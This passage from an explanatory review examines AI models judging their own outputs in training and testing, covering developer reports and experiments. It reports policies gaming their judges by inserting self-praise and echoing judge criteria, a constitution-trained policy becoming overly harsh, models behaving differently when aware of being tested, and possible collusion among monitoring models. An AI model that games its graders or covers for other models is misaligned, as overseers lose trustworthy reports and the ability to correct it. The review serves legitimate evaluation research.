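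An outside model has a clearer advantage when the reward is the judge's own probability for an answer. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B by rewarding answers to which either Qwen itself or a larger Gemma model assigned high probability. The model trained on its own probabilities beat the original in 63% of comparisons, and the one trained on Gemma's beat it in 70%. Gemma was also more capable, so it is again hard to tell whether its independence or its ability made the difference.

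There is some evidence that using the same model as writer and judge matters in itself. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small models write lists of invented syllables or numbers. The judge was a copy of the same model with an added preference for one animal, such as elephants, and the reward for each list was the probability the judge gave it. The lists never named an animal, yet in 17 of 46 usable combinations the trained model's own preference moved reliably toward the judge's animal. Kim and Choi detected no such transfer when the judge came from another model family.

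The shifts were very small, typically changing the relative probability of two animal names by several percent. The reward was again a probability, not a written verdict. Still, a judge's scores can evidently carry information that only a closely related model picks up. A comparison at equal accuracy would need to check for such side effects as well as differences in the number of correct answers.

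## Self-judging in the training and testing of released models

Developers train released models on models' verdicts, but those that describe the process in detail tie those verdicts to written rules, human grades or tasks that software can check. They also report failures like those in the research experiments, including a policy that learned to praise its own output. In the best-controlled test of a finished model, Claude Mythos 5.1 showed a very small bias, grading a transcript about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that Claude produced it.

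### Written principles at Anthropic

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced an early version of self-judging in training in *Constitutional AI*. In the first stage, a model answers prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, criticizes each answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. The researchers then fine-tune a model on the rewrites. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and a judge picks the one that better follows a principle drawn from a list of 16. A reward model learns from these choices and supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

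A language model separate from the policy judged only harmlessness, and people supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. Harmlessness has no set of correct answers to check against, so the reward depended on how the judge interpreted the principles. When training went on too long, the policy became too harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers. The judge was overconfident when it reasoned before choosing. Its probabilities were usually close to 0% or 100%, and the policy behaved better when the researchers kept them between 40% and 60%.

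In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer document that explains how Claude should behave and why. According to the announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to produce training data, including example conversations, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers. The rankings are therefore still based on written principles, but a Claude model interprets those principles.

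Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions that hired workers also help by choosing between answers, and it lists synthetic data from other models among the training material. Its description of the training process doesn't give the proportions, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reward comes from Claude's own verdicts.

### Kimi K2 as its own critic

The Chinese company Moonshot describes a more direct form of self-judging in *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025). For requests with no answer key, K2 writes several answers and ranks them through pairwise comparisons. The criteria include general values, rules against reward hacking, and instructions that human annotators wrote for particular kinds of request.

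These verdicts depend partly on training signals from outside the model. Before reinforcement learning, the Kimi Team fine-tuned K2 on preference data to make it a competent judge. During reinforcement learning, the judge keeps training on K2's answers to problems that software can check. The team expects this to improve its verdicts on open-ended requests too. That is plausible for skills such as spotting a contradiction, but practice at checking arithmetic may do little to improve its judgment of essays.

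One rule forbids opening an answer with a compliment to the user, and another forbids explaining why the answer is good. Without these rules, the judge would presumably reward such sentences. The team acknowledges that its criteria may favor answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous, partly because the criteria discourage qualifications. Similarly, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small model to argue about moral dilemmas, and its arguments became firmer but not better.

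Moonshot's later report on Kimi K2.5 (2026) describes judge models that use several alternative sets of criteria, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit any one set.

### Grading the self-assessment in DeepSeekMath-V2

Mathematical proofs give a judge more to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek describe a model they built to write proofs and assess its own work. They had found that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate judge could easily find the flaws.

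They therefore trained a dedicated judge on proofs that human experts had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. A second judge, also trained on expert grades, checks whether the faults that the first one lists are real. The policy writes a proof followed by an assessment of it, and

reward = 0.76 × judge's score for the proof + 0.24 × score for the self-assessment

The self-assessment scores well if its verdict matches the judge's and the second judge accepts its reasoning. The table shows the reward in four cases, assuming the judge is right and the second judge finds no other problem.

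| Proof | Policy's own verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.00 |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.76 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.24 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0 |

In self-rewarding training, a model can increase its reward by approving its own mistakes. Here, approving a mistake earns no reward and admitting one earns a small reward, because training grades the policy's judgment of its own output instead of using that judgment as the reward.

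In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the human experts' grades with labels based on many automated verdicts, which the second judge had checked. The policy also started each round from the judge's weights, so the two may miss some of the same errors. Still, the finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In a smaller experiment, He and colleagues found that self-verification kept improving a model on a task with easily checked answers, without the collapse they saw when they rewarded confidence.

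### Self-praise in Qwen-AgentWorld

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives the clearest account of a policy exploiting its judge. The model it describes simulates the software that AI agents work with. For example, given a terminal command, it predicts what the terminal would display. During reinforcement learning, a language model scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The reward was the average score multiplied by five, so it ranged from 5 to 25.

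The policy learned to insert praise into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised the score without making the simulation more accurate. Moonshot's rule against explaining why an answer is good targets much the same behavior.

The Qwen Team doesn't identify the judge in its description of the reward, so it isn't clear whether the same model wrote and judged the predictions. The episode is evidence of judge hacking but not necessarily of self-preference, because this kind of praise could also sway an unrelated judge.

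The team made three changes:

- For some of the data, a program checks the prediction and awards 0 or 25. The judge's scores and these checks count in a ratio of 9 to 1.
- The judge's instructions separate content that has only one correct form from content that can vary. The first kind must match exactly, so praise inserted there earns nothing.
- The software passes only the predicted output to the judge, which keeps any praise in the policy's reasoning from affecting the score.

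The team reports that these measures worked, but the first would be weak alone. If the 9-to-1 ratio applies to each prediction, praise that raises the judge's score by 5 points without affecting the program's check still raises the reward by 4.5 points. The check guarantees some reward for accuracy but leaves an incentive to flatter the judge, which exact matching removes wherever it applies.

The Qwen Team also tried simpler verdicts. In one version, the judge chose whether the policy's prediction or the starting model's was closer to the real output. Training was slow because the judge's choice was unstable when both predictions were plausible. In another, the judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real system, and the policy barely improved because the judge rejected too many good predictions.

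### The missing comparison

No developer appears to have published a comparison that isolates the effect of self-judging in the training of a released model. Developers instead report results for finished models that learned from many kinds of reward. Kimi K2's benchmark scores, for example, can't show whether its self-critique helped, did nothing, or slightly reduced the gains from training on checkable tasks.

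Reports of failures also leave out the ones developers miss. Developers noticed phrases like "you are valued" and "completed successfully" because they are easy to see. A gradual shift toward plausible errors or predictable wording would be much harder to notice without correct answers for comparison.

### Tests with named authors

Developers can test finished models for self-preference. Anthropic's researchers included such a test in Bloom, a tool that automatically writes test scenarios, runs them and scores the results. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical scenario in which the model must choose the best of several research abstracts that are about equally good, one of which is supposedly its own work. Claude Opus 4.1 then rates from 1 to 10 how strongly the model favored itself, and a rating of 7 or more counts as self-preference.

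The researchers tested 16 models with three sets of 100 scenarios each. In the results Anthropic published, Claude Opus 4.5 favored itself in 43% of scenarios, while most of the GPT models favored themselves in 53% to 61%.

These figures are hard to interpret because they have no baseline. A model that chooses at random between two equally good abstracts will pick its own half the time. An earlier test, in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, measured how much more often a model chose an option when it was labeled with the model's name. If a model picks an abstract 40% of the time without the label and 43% of the time with it, the label makes little difference, but Bloom might still report a rate of up to 43%.

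The ranking of models may be more reliable than the percentages. Bloom put four Claude models in the same order as the earlier test had, with Sonnet 4.5 the least biased. Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased under nearly all settings, but the order of the other three changed considerably with how much reasoning the testing model used.

Claude Sonnet 4 also showed less bias when it reasoned more, but this was because it more often noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, not because it chose more evenly. Declining is sensible in a test that names the author, but it wouldn't help in ordinary judging, where the model doesn't know which text is its own. Some models may also behave better because they recognize that they are being tested. When Gupta and colleagues excluded conversations in which Sonnet 4.5 seemed aware of being tested, or which had other flaws, its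 measured bias rose slightly.

Bloom writes new scenarios for each run, so it isn't suited to changing one detail while keeping everything else the same. The test in the Mythos 5.1 system card changes only the stated source of a transcript. Claude grades transcripts of unacceptable behavior, such as misleading a user or acting without permission. It grades each one twice, once told that Claude produced it and once told that another leading model did.

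bias = score when labeled as Claude's − score when labeled as another model's

Because the transcript is identical, its quality can't explain the difference. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias, meaning one that is reliably above zero, though it is small at 0.1 points out of 10. *Section 4b*, a published summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a marginal bias of less than 0.2 points for that model and for Opus 4.6. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed more favoritism.

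The effect is also much smaller than the one Chae and colleagues found when they labeled story elements as the judge's own. One reason may be that taste matters less when judging plainly unacceptable behavior. A small average bias is compatible with rare but serious cases. If Claude were 5 points more lenient on 2% of the transcripts and fair on the rest, the average bias would be 0.1 points.

Anthropic says it is concerned about collusion, in which a Claude model monitoring other Claude models lets bad behavior pass. The test is more relevant to that concern than to self-rewarding training, where equal leniency toward all outputs cancels out.

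Anthropic's test also doesn't measure a preference for a familiar style or for shared mistakes, since the text never changes. A model could score zero on this test and still overrate its own unlabeled answers, as Claude Opus 5 did in the medical test by Ansari and colleagues. OpenAI and Google don't appear to have published comparable tests of their own models.

### Claude models as examiners of Claude

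Self-preference could also distort the tests that developers use to decide whether to release a model. Bloom uses a Claude model to rate Claude models. Gupta and colleagues chose Opus 4.1 because its ratings correlated best with human ratings, at 0.86 across 40 transcripts. They had refined the instructions partly by studying the errors of Claude judges, which may have given those judges an advantage. Agreement on 40 transcripts of mixed behaviors also can't show that Opus 4.1 is equally strict with Claude and its competitors.

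A second judge from another company can partly check for self-preference. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the grader and one of the models tested. It scored as more even-handed than GPT-5 and Llama 4, and about level with Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts, and the two judges disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed even though one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. The judges applied different standards, so their disagreement alone doesn't show favoritism by either.

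Other parts of the process are harder to cross-check. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected that Claude models, including Opus 4.6 itself, had done much of the evaluation of Opus 4.6. Under time pressure, Anthropic had also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to test it. A debugging error could affect the results even if every judge were impartial.
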